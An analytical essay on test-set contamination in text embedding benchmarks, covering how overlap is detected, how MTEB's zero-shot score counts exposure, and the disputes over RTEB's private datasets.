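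E5-Mistral, an embedding model built on the language model Mistral-7B, was trained on MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, FEVER and Quora's duplicate questions, all of which are also in BEIR (*Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, 2024). The developers used only the training splits. The full training set, which also included other public datasets and synthetic data, had about 1.8 million examples.

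The synthetic examples came from OpenAI's language models, mainly GPT-4. The developers prompted the model to think of useful tasks, then to write a query, a relevant document and a misleading one for each. Some of the sample tasks in their prompts closely resemble tests in MTEB. One is to find a document that argues against a given argument, as in ArguAna. Another is to find the titles of papers that cite a given paper, while the SCIDOCS task is to find papers that the given paper cites. Separate prompts produced sentences with graded similarity and translations of varying quality.

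Training on synthetic data can teach a model a benchmark's labelling rule without showing it any test text. ArguAna, for example, rewards a model for ranking a text that opposes the query's claim above one that supports it, whereas in most searches the supporting text should rank at least as high. A model trained on synthetic debates may therefore do well on ArguAna without being better at unfamiliar tasks, and a search for copied text would not reveal this.

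Synthetic data can also contain real test items if the language model that writes it has memorised them. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports several cases in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks generated by a GPT model.

A larger check found little overlap. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used language models to rewrite web pages, then searched the results for ten-word sequences from test items. In the worst case, 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents (0.057%) had a match. The paper calls this negligible, but ReasonRank shows that a small share of the training data can affect a large share of a test, so the number of test items with a match would be more informative.

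### Translated corpora

Idahl and colleagues translated their 155 million documents into 36 languages to make training data for language models. They released the translations without removing the documents they had flagged in English. If every flagged document was translated into all 36 languages, the collection contains about 1.26 million translations of flagged documents.

These copies are hard to find. If a developer searches the Finnish part for text from Belebele, the English version of the test won't match because it is in another language. The Finnish version probably won't match either, since a professional translator and a machine rarely choose the same words for a whole sentence.

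Searching the English originals first is easier because each translation keeps its source document's identifier. Developers can use the identifiers of flagged English documents to delete their translations in all languages.

Idahl and colleagues consider the risk low because a small language model trained on the English documents scored about the same on five tests with and without the flagged documents. But those tests did not include BoolQ, which had most of the matches, or any retrieval test.

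Translated corpora can also resemble a benchmark in subject matter without containing copies of it. Idahl and colleagues found the 20 nearest documents to each item in several multilingual tests, searching a pool of translated and native web text. For ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions originally in English, an average of 82% of these documents were translations. A model trained on translated text may therefore have an advantage on tests that also come from English.

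### Exact matching and the E5-Mistral audit

The simplest way to find overlap is to look for identical texts. Developers first remove differences in capital letters and spacing, then check whether each test text also appears in the training data. This is fast even for large datasets, but it misses copies that differ by even one word.

E5-Mistral's developers used this method to compare their training data with the MTEB test sets. They sorted the matches into three kinds:

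| Kind of overlap | Example | Number reported | Counted as contamination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common short texts | "what does that mean" | none given | No |
| Test questions | Questions in both DBPedia's test set and TriviaQA's training set | 4 | Yes, but too few to matter |
| Shared corpus | Wikipedia passages used by DBPedia, Natural Questions and TriviaQA | none given | No |

They concluded that overlap was unlikely to change their main findings. That is reasonable for exact copies of test questions, but the other two exclusions are harder to assess without counts. A common sentence is harmless when it appears alone, but in a classification test it matters whether the training data also included its label. A shared corpus is normal in retrieval research, but a model trained on questions about the same passages is no longer searching unfamiliar text.

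The audit could not find reworded questions. Later checks often add methods that can, but Lee and colleagues relied on matching query texts to check the 137,000 examples they used to train a medical embedding model. They found 2 of 6,127 test queries in the training data for one task, 20 of 4,143 for a second and none of 2,040 for a third. The 20 were short medical terms such as "airway resistance". They did not consider these matches leakage, but they checked only the queries, not the documents.

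### Shared word sequences

To find partial copies, developers compare n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. *BRIEF-Pro* (2025) measures the overlap between a test text and a training text as

overlap = (5-grams of the test text that also occur in the training text) / (all 5-grams of the test text)

The invented sentence "The ferry to the island runs twice a day from April to October" has 13 words and therefore nine 5-grams. If a copy has "sails" instead of "runs", the five 5-grams that contain the changed word no longer match. Four remain, so the overlap is 4/9, or 0.44. The sentence's only 13-gram no longer matches either. A paraphrase such as "Boats leave for the island two times daily between spring and autumn" has no 5-gram in common with the original.

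Short sequences produce many false matches because unrelated texts often contain the same stock phrases. *IronLLM* (2026) reduces this problem by giving rare 5-grams more weight than common ones. Other developers use longer sequences. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) describes a search for 13-word sequences shared between its training sets and its tests. The search found one argument that appeared in both LogiQA 2.0, a training dataset, and MMLU, an exam-style test. Excluding training datasets that share a name with a test would not have prevented this overlap.

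Matching long word sequences is a poor way to find overlapping search queries, because queries can be too short to match. The MS MARCO query mentioned earlier, "How long is super bowl game", has six words, so Idahl and colleagues could not have found it by looking for sequences of 8 to 13 words. Their method can find passages, but an overlap exposes a model to a test pair only when it includes the query too.

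Their rule for removing documents also misses test passages that many websites have copied. They flagged a document only if the matching sequence occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus, a limit that avoids flagging stock phrases.

Averages can hide overlap too. BRIEF-Pro trains a model that shortens retrieved documents before another model answers from them. To check for leakage, it measures each test text's highest overlap with any training text, then averages these values over each dataset. The averages were below 0.1, which the paper describes as negligible. But an average of 0.1 could mean that every test text has a 10% overlap or that one in ten is a complete copy. The paper also states that no test queries or their supporting texts are in the training data, which is stronger evidence against exposure to test pairs.

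### Embedding similarity

Embeddings can reveal reworded copies that share few word sequences with the original. The usual procedure is:

1. Embed every test text and every training text with the same model.
2. Find the training texts nearest to each test text.
3. Flag pairs whose cosine similarity is above a chosen threshold.
4. Have a person or a language model check the flagged pairs.

Kim and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.99 for the ReasonRank queries. Texts that similar nearly always differ only in small details, so the method probably missed paraphrases. With a lower threshold, more of the flagged pairs are different questions on the same subject. IronLLM's developers chose 0.8 and had a language model, and then people, check the results.

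A similarity threshold that works for one embedding model may not suit another, because some models give unrelated texts high similarities. The model's weaknesses also limit the method. An English model may miss a translated test item, and a multilingual one may miss it in languages it represents poorly. If a test passage is one paragraph of a long web page, the embedding of the whole page may not be close to the passage's, so the page has to be split first.

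The computation needed to embed every training text also limits the method. IronLLM's developers used it only on their instruction data and checked the much larger pretraining corpus by matching word sequences.

### Tests on the model itself

All of these methods require the training data. When it is not available, researchers can look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a test called CoDeC for this purpose. It works on a whole dataset:

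1. Give the language model one text from the dataset and record the average log-probability it assigns to the text's actual tokens.
2. Put another text from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
3. Subtract the first value from the second.
4. Repeat this for all the texts. The score is the percentage for which the difference is negative.

The extra text usually improves the model's predictions on a dataset it hasn't seen, because the text provides examples of the style and subject. If the model has memorised the dataset, the extra text adds little and can disturb the memorised sequence. The score is the percentage of texts that become less predictable, so a dataset of 1,000 texts in which 850 do gets 85%.

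Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data is public. It separated datasets the models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one.

The unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so some of the separation could come from differences in date or type of text. But in a further experiment, the researchers trained four models on chosen datasets, and the scores rose above 90% each time.

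A high CoDeC score does not prove that the test was in the training data, because training on closely related text can also raise it. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%. The researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. CoDeC also can't identify which items a model has seen.

Such tests are not always reliable. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that developers of reasoning models can easily evade contamination detection.

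CoDeC is better suited to the language model an embedding model is built on than to the embedding model itself, because a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, while an embedding model gives one list of numbers for the whole text. E5-Mistral, for example, takes this list from the network's internal state at the last token. Researchers can run CoDeC on Mistral-7B, but the result covers only the training before the contrastive stage, not the question-passage pairs that E5-Mistral's developers added later.

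Someone with the finished model's weights could reattach the layer that predicts tokens. But contrastive training does not reward correct token predictions, so the token probabilities may have changed for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Users of a commercial embedding service usually can't try this, because they receive only the embeddings.

### What developers disclose

MTEB keeps a record of the training datasets that each model's developers have declared. *MVEB* (2026), which introduced a benchmark for video embeddings, compared the records of 33 models with the names of its own tasks:

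- For 15 models, at least one declared training dataset was also a benchmark task. The highest overlap was 65%.
- For 11 models, no declared dataset matched a task.
- For seven models, the developers had not listed their datasets individually.

The last group includes recent models such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Jina-Embeddings-v5-omni. MVEB marks their overlap as unknown, where the default would have shown none.

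Comparing dataset names reveals in-domain training but not copied text. It would have missed the four DBPedia questions in TriviaQA and the argument that appears in both LogiQA 2.0 and MMLU. It would also miss synthetic tasks modelled on a benchmark and web pages that contain test documents.

When researchers have no information about a model's training data, they sometimes infer exposure from unusually high scores. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) reports that a Gemini embedding model found over ten percentage points more of the relevant items in its top ten results than similar models did. The paper takes this as strong evidence that Google had trained the model on closely related data. But a better model would also score higher, so the lead alone does not establish that the model was trained on such data.

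Developers of embedding models often build on other companies' models, so even detailed disclosure of their own data leaves gaps. E5-Mistral's developers listed their datasets and published their prompts, but they could not check what Mistral-7B and GPT-4 had been trained on. They argued that comparisons remain fair if other researchers use the same models. That argument holds when both embedding models are built on Mistral-7B and trained with GPT-4 data, but not when one is compared with keyword search or a model built on a different base model.

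Tateno notes a similar limit for BGE-M3. Its developers disclose that they trained on data from benchmark datasets, but this doesn't rule out that pretraining also included test text by accident.

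## How much does exposure raise a score, and what does the zero-shot score tell?

A search for copied text can show that test material was in the training data, but not how many points it added to the score. To measure that, researchers have to train the same model with and without the material and compare the scores. The few such comparisons suggest that the effect depends heavily on the kind of exposure. Further training on a benchmark's documents had no clear effect on the average score, but training on a benchmark's own datasets added several points.

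### Training on the documents

BRIGHT's makers tested whether leaked documents would inflate scores on their benchmark. Su, Yen and colleagues (2024), in *BRIGHT*, took GritLM, an embedding model with 7 billion parameters that can also generate text, and continued its training on material for the seven Stack Exchange subsets. The training had two parts:

- In the first, GritLM practised predicting the next token on the corpus documents, both relevant and irrelevant.
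- The second was contrastive training on forum posts paired with their answers, not with the cited pages that BRIGHT counts as relevant.

The training therefore included test documents but did not match any test query with its relevant documents. After ten passes through the data, the average nDCG@10 (multiplied by 100) went from 20.5 to 20.4.

| Forum | Before | After ten passes | Lowest and highest along the way | Estimated share of the corpus used |
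|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 25.0 | 21.1 | 18.7–24.3 | all |
| Earth science | 32.8 | 25.5 | 23.6–29.0 | 41% |
| Economics | 19.0 | 18.8 | 13.5–20.0 | all |
| Psychology | 19.9 | 30.7 | 19.3–30.7 | all |
| Robotics | 17.3 | 12.7 | 9.6–14.6 | 87% |
| Stack Overflow | 11.6 | 12.1 | 8.5–14.3 | 9% |
| Sustainable living | 18.0 | 21.9 | 16.5–22.4 | all |
| Average | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.1–21.0 | |

Su and colleagues conclude that BRIGHT is robust even when the documents are fully exposed, but their experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Although the average was stable, scores in individual fields changed substantially in both directions. Psychology gained 10.8 points and was above its starting score after nine of the ten passes, while biology, earth science and robotics were below theirs after every pass.

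The experiment also has no control group. Further training can damage a model regardless of the text, and the average had dropped to 16.1 after the second pass. If exposure added three points and the extra training removed three, the average would look the same as it does here. Training a second copy of GritLM in the same way on forum text from outside BRIGHT would separate the two effects.

The exposure may also have been incomplete, because Su and colleagues split the documents into chunks of 2,048 tokens and sampled at most 3,200 of them. The last column of the table estimates how much of each corpus that covers, assuming the limit applied to each forum separately and every pass used the same sample. Stack Overflow's long documents would fill about 37,000 chunks, so the model would have trained on only a small part of them.

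Idahl and colleagues also found little difference between results with and without flagged documents, but their comparison included no retrieval test. So there is no good evidence that document exposure alone raises retrieval scores much, though either study could easily have missed an effect of one or two points.

### Training on the benchmark's datasets

The clearest measurement of in-domain training comes from *Making Text Embedders Few-Shot Learners* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which compares two versions of bge-en-icl built on the same language model, Mistral-7B. The first was trained on the public datasets that E5-Mistral's developers chose, five of which are in BEIR. The second was trained on a larger collection with many more of MTEB's datasets, including the arXiv, Reddit and Stack Exchange clustering data.

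The table shows how many tasks in the older English MTEB use datasets named in each collection, and gives the scores of the two versions.

| Task type | Tasks | In first collection | In second collection | First version | Second version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 15 | 5 | 7 | 59.59 | 61.67 | +2.08 |
| Reranking | 4 | 0 | 2 | 56.85 | 59.66 | +2.81 |
| Clustering | 11 | 0 | 11 | 42.61 | 57.51 | +14.90 |
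| Classification | 12 | 0 | 8 | 75.47 | 88.62 | +13.15 |
| Pair classification | 3 | 0 | 0 | 87.87 | 86.93 | −0.94 |
| Semantic similarity | 10 | 0 | 3 | 83.30 | 83.74 | +0.44 |
| Summarization | 1 | 0 | 0 | 29.52 | 30.75 | +1.23 |
| All | 56 | 5 | 31 | 64.67 | 71.24 | +6.57 |

Clustering and classification account for 5.7 of the 6.6 points. Labels in these two task types often follow a website's or an annotator's conventions, such as the first-listed arXiv category, and training on a dataset gives a model many examples of its convention. The second collection also includes the emotion data on which the two best embedding models did much better than people. Gains of this size make it plausible that those models did better because they had trained on that data.

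Li and colleagues also tested both versions with a few worked examples before each query, which can also convey a convention. In clustering, the examples raised the first version's score by 3.9 points and the second's by only 0.4, which fits the idea that the second version had already learned the conventions in training. But the examples closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two versions, so the second version gained much more from training than a few examples could provide.

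The 6.6 points don't measure exposure alone. The second collection also left out four Chinese and multilingual datasets, which may have helped an English test. Li and colleagues describe the collections by dataset, not by split, so it is unclear whether the training texts included any test items.

### Do the gains carry over to new data?

Learning to separate algebraic geometry from functional analysis could be useful well beyond one test. To see whether the second version was better in general, Li and colleagues ran both versions on AIR-Bench, a retrieval benchmark with test data generated by language models. They report that this data does not overlap with their training data.

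The second version did slightly worse there. Its average on the question-answering part fell from 53.60 to 52.93, and on the part with long documents, the share of relevant passages in the top ten fell from 74.86% to 73.75%. Li and colleagues suggest that the additional MTEB data caused overfitting. But most of the question-answering drop came from one of the eight datasets, on law, and three of the eight scores rose slightly, so it is safer to conclude that a two-point gain in MTEB retrieval did not carry over to other retrieval tests.

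AIR-Bench has no clustering or classification tasks, so it cannot show whether the largest gains carried over. A fair test could use papers from a server whose categories neither version had trained on.

In more recent work, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-8B further on code changes, which made it better at finding the code to edit but worse on older code search datasets. This in-domain training is useful to anyone who needs that kind of search, but the gain is not a sign of better embeddings in general.

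Luke Merrick, a developer of the Arctic Embed models, wrote in January 2025 that some other models did well on MIRACL but much less well on CLEF, a little-known benchmark they had not been trained on. Merrick saw this as a sign of overfitting to MIRACL. That may be right, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and Merrick's team competes with the models it criticised.

### How MTEB counts exposure

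Few developers publish two versions of a model, so MTEB's maintainers use a simple count instead. Their zero-shot score is

z = 1 − n_train / n_total

where n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n_train is the number of those on which the model has trained. A model that trained on 2 of the 41 datasets in the newer English benchmark gets 1 − 2/41 = 0.951. That is in line with the 95% that *Maintaining MTEB* reports for E5-Mistral. The two datasets are probably HotpotQA and FEVER.

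Li and colleagues use "zero-shot" differently, to mean that no worked examples precede the query, so their "zero-shot" results include datasets from the training data.

A model's zero-shot score depends on the benchmark. E5-Mistral was trained on five of BEIR's 15 datasets, so its zero-shot score there is 67%. On the older English MTEB, which has 56 tasks, the same training gives 91%. A model can also have a high score for a whole benchmark but a lower one for the task type a reader cares about. If the two datasets in the newer benchmark that E5-Mistral was trained on are both among its ten retrieval tasks, the model's zero-shot score for retrieval is 80%.

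### Mean scores plotted against zero-shot scores

*Maintaining MTEB* plots models' mean scores on the older English benchmark against their zero-shot scores. According to the caption, the highest-ranking models get their scores by training on benchmark tasks, and models with lower scores may generalise better.

The plot cannot establish the first claim because the models differ in more than exposure. Developers who want to top the leaderboard are likely to train on more of its datasets, but they may also use larger networks, better base models and more data of every kind. Newer models have had more public datasets to train on, but they also benefit from several years of better methods. Any of these differences could give the more exposed models higher scores, even if exposure had no effect.

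Comparing two versions of one model removes most of these differences. Based on the count of dataset names in the table above, bge-en-icl's zero-shot score falls from 91% in the first version to 45% (1 − 31/56) in the second, while its mean score rises by 6.6 points. This supports the maintainers' view that training on benchmark tasks can move a model far up the ranking, but we can't infer from it how much of any other model's score comes from exposure.

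Models with the same zero-shot score can also have different benchmark scores. Li and colleagues list an average MTEB score for E5-Mistral of 64.56 when trained only on public datasets and 66.63 with its full training data, which adds synthetic examples. The synthetic examples don't come from a named benchmark dataset, so they don't change the zero-shot score. Some of the developers' sample tasks closely resembled MTEB tests, which could explain the 2.1-point rise, but so could more varied training data.

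### The dispute over hiding models

x-tabdeveloping (2025), in *Zero shot*, added a filter for zero-shot models to the leaderboard's code in January 2025. The aim was to let readers compare models on tasks that were new to all of them. The difficulty was what to do with models whose developers had not disclosed their training data, including popular commercial ones.

A contributor with the user name orionw wanted to hide models whose training data was undisclosed. orionw argued that continuing to show them would give developers a reason to keep their data secret. Since companies pay close attention to the leaderboard, hiding these models by default could change how companies train. To accommodate trade secrets, orionw proposed that companies certify that they had not trained on MTEB data, without saying what they had used.

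Kenneth Enevoldsen, one of the maintainers, feared that a strict filter would leave most benchmarks nearly empty, and that users who could not find the models they wanted would switch it off or go to another leaderboard. Enevoldsen would recommend a commercial model with unknown training data to a friend, but probably not a model fine-tuned on the benchmark's training splits.

The maintainers adopted three settings: strict, lenient and unfiltered. The lenient setting became the default. It showed models with a zero-shot score of 100% and hid those with lower scores. It also showed models with unknown training data, but marked them with a warning sign.

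Suppose two developers both train on HotpotQA, but only one reports it. Under the lenient setting, the default view would have hidden that developer's model and kept the other's. According to *Maintaining MTEB*, users objected that the filter punished transparency by hiding strong models whose developers had disclosed their training data. The strict setting would have removed the advantage of not reporting, but it would still have hidden the model whose developer reported.

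The maintainers then stopped hiding models by default and gave readers more detailed information on exposure instead. A model trained on one of 41 datasets can now appear with a zero-shot score of 98%, next to one with 45%, and readers can decide how much exposure they accept. Developers who disclose a little exposure no longer have their models hidden by default, although the prospect of a low score next to a model's name may still discourage some developers from disclosing a lot.

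The leaderboard has since had another redesign. According to Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard for Transparent AI*, users can now see whether a model trained on benchmark data or was evaluated zero-shot, and can view the datasets and their descriptions. They can also filter results by subject, language and task, and compare selected models. The article is a weak source because a language model wrote it and no editor checked it.

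### Differences that the percentage hides

The zero-shot score weights every dataset equally, but the effect of training on a dataset varies widely. If all the changes in Li and colleagues' comparison came from the newly added datasets, each added similarity dataset would have gained about 1.5 points, each clustering dataset 14.9 and each classification dataset 19.7. Training on any one of them lowers the zero-shot score by 1/56, or 1.8 percentage points.

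The amount of training doesn't affect the count either. Training once on 500 examples from a dataset adds 1 to n_train, and so does training several times on 500,000. The formula also doesn't distinguish between splits, so training on a test split, which is contamination, lowers the score exactly as much as training on the official training split. MTEB's form for describing models has room to name the split, and its sample entry records training on ArguAna's test split. In the discussion of the filter, Enevoldsen pointed out that it had no category for models trained on test data.

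The result also depends on whether closely related datasets count as matches. Li and colleagues' second collection includes AmazonReviews but not AmazonPolarity, so a count by exact name treats AmazonPolarity as unseen. Yet the two have the same kind of text and labels, so training on one prepares a model well for the other. A count by exact name can also miss translations, synthetic imitations, and files of forum titles and bodies.

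The count usually omits pretraining text because developers do not list it dataset by dataset. Based on the evidence from BRIGHT, this omission may matter less than the others, at least when the pretraining text contains documents without matching queries.

The largest gap in the zero-shot score is undisclosed training data. If a developer doesn't list a model's training datasets, n_train is unknown. Setting it to zero would give the model a score of 100%, an error that MVEB avoids. Even a published list depends on the developer's honesty and memory, since nobody else can check it without the training data.

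Given these limits, the zero-shot score is more useful as a warning than as a guarantee. A low score means that the model's mean score includes many tasks whose datasets it trained on, while a high score means only that the developer declared training on few of the benchmark's datasets. *Maintaining MTEB* calls the measure a coarse estimate, and *Introducing RTEB*, the announcement of a newer retrieval benchmark, treats zero-shot results on public tests as only an approximation of how well a model generalises.

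### Why the English benchmark dropped two datasets

The maintainers also tried to reduce exposure by changing the benchmark. Enevoldsen and colleagues intended the newer English version, MTEB(eng, v2), as a zero-shot benchmark, so they left out MS MARCO and Natural Questions, two datasets often used for training.

Their other aim was speed. Testing a medium-sized language model on the old version could take two days on one graphics processor. They started from its 56 tasks, replaced them with smaller versions and cut the list to 54. They then shortened it further:

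1. Take one task away and use the models' scores on the remaining tasks to predict their scores on it, with a linear regression.
2. Repeat this for every task and find the one with the most predictable scores.
3. Remove that task, unless this would eliminate a whole task type or the prediction error is above 0.2 standard deviations.
4. Start again, and stop when the predicted and actual scores of the most predictable task have a Spearman correlation below 0.9.

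This left 41 tasks. The procedure removes tasks for being redundant, not for being exposed. It might even tend to keep tasks that only some models had trained on, because scores on those tasks would be harder to predict from scores on the rest.

Leaving out the two datasets removed only part of the overlap with training data. E5-Mistral's zero-shot score is 95%, so even this early model had trained on some of the remaining tasks. The overlap is much larger for bge-en-icl, which came out before the new version. Its second training collection covers 31 of the 56 old tasks, leaving 25 uncovered. If each of the 41 new tasks corresponds to a different old one, at most 25 of them are uncovered, so the model's zero-shot score on the new benchmark is at most 25/41, or 61%.

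MTEB's *Available Benchmarks* still lists both datasets under BEIR, so a BEIR average includes them even though the newer English average does not.

This matters when comparing models with close scores. For example, *Eight Weeks to #1* (Corners, 2026) claims that Ingot-8B-R3 took first place on the newer English benchmark with a mean of 75.99, 0.76 points ahead of Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It attributes the result to a design that sends each text to specialised parts of the network, but names no training datasets.

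According to Corners, Ingot's high Borda count shows consistency across all 41 tasks and cannot come from over-optimising for a handful of them. A high count does mostly rule out over-optimising for a handful, but a model trained on datasets related to most of the tasks would also do well consistently. Eight of the tasks are clustering and eight are classification. If training on the benchmark's datasets raised these scores by as much as it did for bge-en-icl, it would add about 5.5 points to the overall mean, seven times Ingot's lead of 0.76 points. Nothing in the announcement shows that Ingot benefited in this way, but without a list of its training data, readers cannot tell whether its lead comes from the design or from the data.

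## Do private or newly made test sets solve the problem?

If no developer has seen a test, readers don't need a list of training data to trust its scores. Benchmark makers have tried to achieve this by keeping data secret and by making new datasets from recent material. Both methods offer some protection, but only temporarily, and secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the results.

### How RTEB works

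In October 2025, MTEB's maintainers released a beta version of RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, which combines open and private datasets. *Introducing RTEB* lists 20 open and 13 private ones, most of them on law, finance, healthcare or code.

The maintainers publish the corpus, queries and labels of an open dataset, but only a description, some statistics and a few sample items from a private one. To get a score on the private data, a developer opens a request on GitHub and the maintainers run the model. The maintainers have promised not to publish models trained on the private data and to test on it only through public channels.

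RTEB compares models' scores on open and private datasets to detect overfitting. Suppose one model scores 0.80 on the open datasets and 0.65 on the private ones, while another scores 0.72 and 0.70. RTEB would treat the first model's drop as a sign that it had overfitted to public tests. RTEB reports that some models already show a notable drop. But a drop could also mean that the private datasets are harder.

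Without private data, people have to infer overfitting from odd results on public tests. MongoDB, which owns the embedding company Voyage AI, gives Jina-v2-code as an example. That model scored 0.41 on CoSQA, while its competitors, including a Voyage AI model, scored between 0.28 and 0.33.

A test set is harder to keep private when it is used on commercial models, because many of them run only on the company's servers. To test one, the maintainers have to send the company the private queries and documents, which it could store.

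### Hidden tests, public text

RTEB's own descriptions show that at least eight of the 13 private datasets use public material:

| Private dataset | Source | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| EnglishFinance1 | TAT-QA, a dataset of questions about tables and text | Its questions |
| EnglishFinance4 | FiQA and Stanford's Alpaca, plus 1,300 pairs from GPT-3.5 | Not described |
| Code1 | Functions from GitHub | Docstrings |
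| JapaneseCode1 | CoNaLa, a programming dataset | Its Japanese questions |
| JapaneseLegal1 | 8,750 records from the Japanese government's law website | Titles |
| FrenchLegal1 | Tax cases from France's highest administrative court | Titles |
| German1 | Several public collections of dialogues | Summaries by annotators |
| French1 | Trivia questions with Wikipedia passages | The trivia questions |

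Keeping these datasets private hides which items the maintainers chose, but the text is still public, and in several cases so are the matching pairs. A developer who trained on titles and bodies from the Japanese law website would be training on the test's pairs without knowing it. The functions in Code1 may also be in existing training sets, because Code1 is built almost the same way as CodeSearchNet, except that it also removes the function's name and arguments. FiQA is one of BEIR's datasets.

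Other descriptions are detailed enough to help someone find the original. The entry for EnglishHealthcare1 lists 2,019 question-answer pairs, 15 annotators with at least a master's degree in biomedical science, and a medical doctor in charge. If a public dataset has the same figures, a developer can find it with a web search.

Keeping a test set private still prevents developers from tuning a model on the hidden queries or picking training examples because they resemble particular test items. But the hidden text may still be in a model's training data. The maintainers could measure the overlap by searching public training sets for the hidden pairs, but *Introducing RTEB* reports no such search.

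### The dispute over access

RTEB began outside MTEB. In April 2025, fzliu (2025), in *[WIP] Add RTEB retrieval code* asked MTEB's maintainers to add its code and datasets. The maintainers objected that RTEB duplicated models and some datasets MTEB already had, and asked for ordinary MTEB tasks instead of a separate system. fzliu is the user name of Frank Liu, whose Hugging Face profile lists membership of both Voyage AI and the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark organisation. Voyage AI has a commercial interest in the results, and MongoDB advertises its models by their accuracy on RTEB.

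Octen, which develops competing models, complained in GitHub issue 3902 that some participants had access to the private datasets and others did not. Its argument would apply even if nobody had trained on test items, because a developer who has read the private tasks knows which subjects and kinds of query matter, and may choose training data accordingly without intending to cheat. Octen also pointed to models whose lead came mainly from their scores on the private datasets.

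According to Octen, core MTEB members acknowledged the structural advantage, and people began to discuss an oversight committee with several parties. Octen does not name the participants it had in mind in its post. Liu's two affiliations link a vendor to the benchmark, but they are not evidence that Voyage AI trained on private data.

MTEB then removed the private column from RTEB's leaderboards, citing issue 3902. It called the removal temporary and linked to an announcement, issue 3934. The same change ranks models on public tasks only and renames the public average "Mean (Task)", previously the name for the average over all tasks. Scores under that name from before and after the change are therefore not comparable. For example, voyage-3-large's score would fall from 0.781 to 0.743 with no change in the model.

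The column had not come back by 30 November 2026, when MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page still had the note about its temporary removal, next to an invitation to submit results on private tasks.

Octen gained from the change. In Octen's own published table, Octen-Embedding-8B leads voyage-3-large by 0.023 over all tasks and by 0.052 on public tasks alone. Octen's complaint could still be valid, because unequal access would be a problem regardless of who raised it.

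### What the public and private scores show

Octen's table has public and private scores for 18 models, and all of them did better on the private datasets, by 0.104 on average. The selection below also shows the gap we would expect from each model's public score, based on a straight line fitted to all 18 models.

| Model | Public | Private | Gap | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.7953 | 0.8157 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
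| voyage-3-large | 0.7434 | 0.8277 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.7310 | 0.7838 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.7218 | 0.8075 | 0.086 | 0.067 |
| Cohere-embed-v4.0 | 0.6534 | 0.7943 | 0.141 | 0.099 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.5805 | 0.6691 | 0.089 | 0.132 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 0.5090 | 0.7091 | 0.200 | 0.165 |

None of these models shows the drop on the private datasets that RTEB's makers describe as a warning sign, probably because those datasets are easier. stephantul's *Evaluating static models on RTEB* found the same pattern in four very simple models that give each word the same list of numbers in every context. They scored 13 to 19 points higher (out of 100) on the private datasets. Queries made from titles are often easy to match, which may be part of the explanation. The open datasets also include hard ones such as APPS.

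The raw gap therefore tells us little about overfitting. We can write it as

gap = d + f − e

where d is how much easier the private datasets are for models in general, f is how well a model suits their particular subjects and languages, and e is how much exposure to the open datasets has raised its public score. Subtracting one model's gap from another's removes d, but leaves the differences in both f and e. A smaller gap than a competitor's can mean more exposure to the open datasets or a worse fit to the private ones.

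Octen presents its small gap as proof that its model does not overfit. If the private datasets are easier for all models, though, a small gap means Octen's model gained less from the easier test than others did. By RTEB's reasoning, that would be a mild sign of overfitting to the open datasets.

Another possible cause is a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 0.80 has less room to improve than one at 0.51. Across the 18 models, the correlation between public score and gap is −0.89, though some of that is arithmetic because the public score is used to calculate the gap. Octen's gap is only 0.013 below the fitted line, while NV-Embed-v2's is 0.043 below it. But the line is not a neutral standard, because if the best models had all trained for the open tasks, their smaller gaps would have affected the line too.

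Comparing Octen's 8B model with its starting point is more informative. According to its model card, the model derives from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and further training added 0.064 to its score on the public datasets and 0.032 on the private ones. The private gain suggests that the training helped beyond the public tests. The public gain is twice as large, which could be because the model overfitted, because the private scores had less room to improve, or because Octen's synthetic data happened to suit the public tasks better. Octen built that data for RTEB's four fields and all 20 of its languages, so both gains partly reflect in-domain training. The private datasets use public sources, so some of their text could also have been in Octen's training data.

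Octen's suspicion about models that do best on private data has the same weakness. voyage-3-large has a larger gap than expected, as it would with privileged access. But Google's gemini-embedding-001 has almost the same gap, and Cohere's model has a much larger one. Unless all three companies had access, something else can produce gaps of this size.

stephantul's results give an example. Two of the static models scored 23.2 and 24.5 on the public datasets but 36.6 and 43.7 on the private ones, so their gaps differ by 5.8 points. The gaps of voyage-3-large and Octen's model differ by 6.4. stephantul notes that the static model with the larger gap learned from labelled pairs, while the other learned to imitate a bigger model.

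Language may also matter. Seven of the 13 private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, compared with three of the 20 open ones, plus MIRACL, which covers many languages. A reader commented below *Introducing RTEB* that English-only models tended to do worse on the private datasets. This could explain NV-Embed-v2's small gap, since it is mainly an English model. A fairer design would pair each private dataset with an open one that has the same language and subject and was built the same way.

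### How secrecy wears off

A private test can lose value even if nobody leaks it, because every published score gives developers some information about it. Suppose equally good versions of a model get scores that vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If a developer submits ten versions and reports only the best score, that score will be about 0.015 too high on average. This is more than the 0.012 gap between voyage-3-large and Octen-Embedding-8B on the private datasets. RTEB's requests are public, so others can at least see how often a developer has tried.

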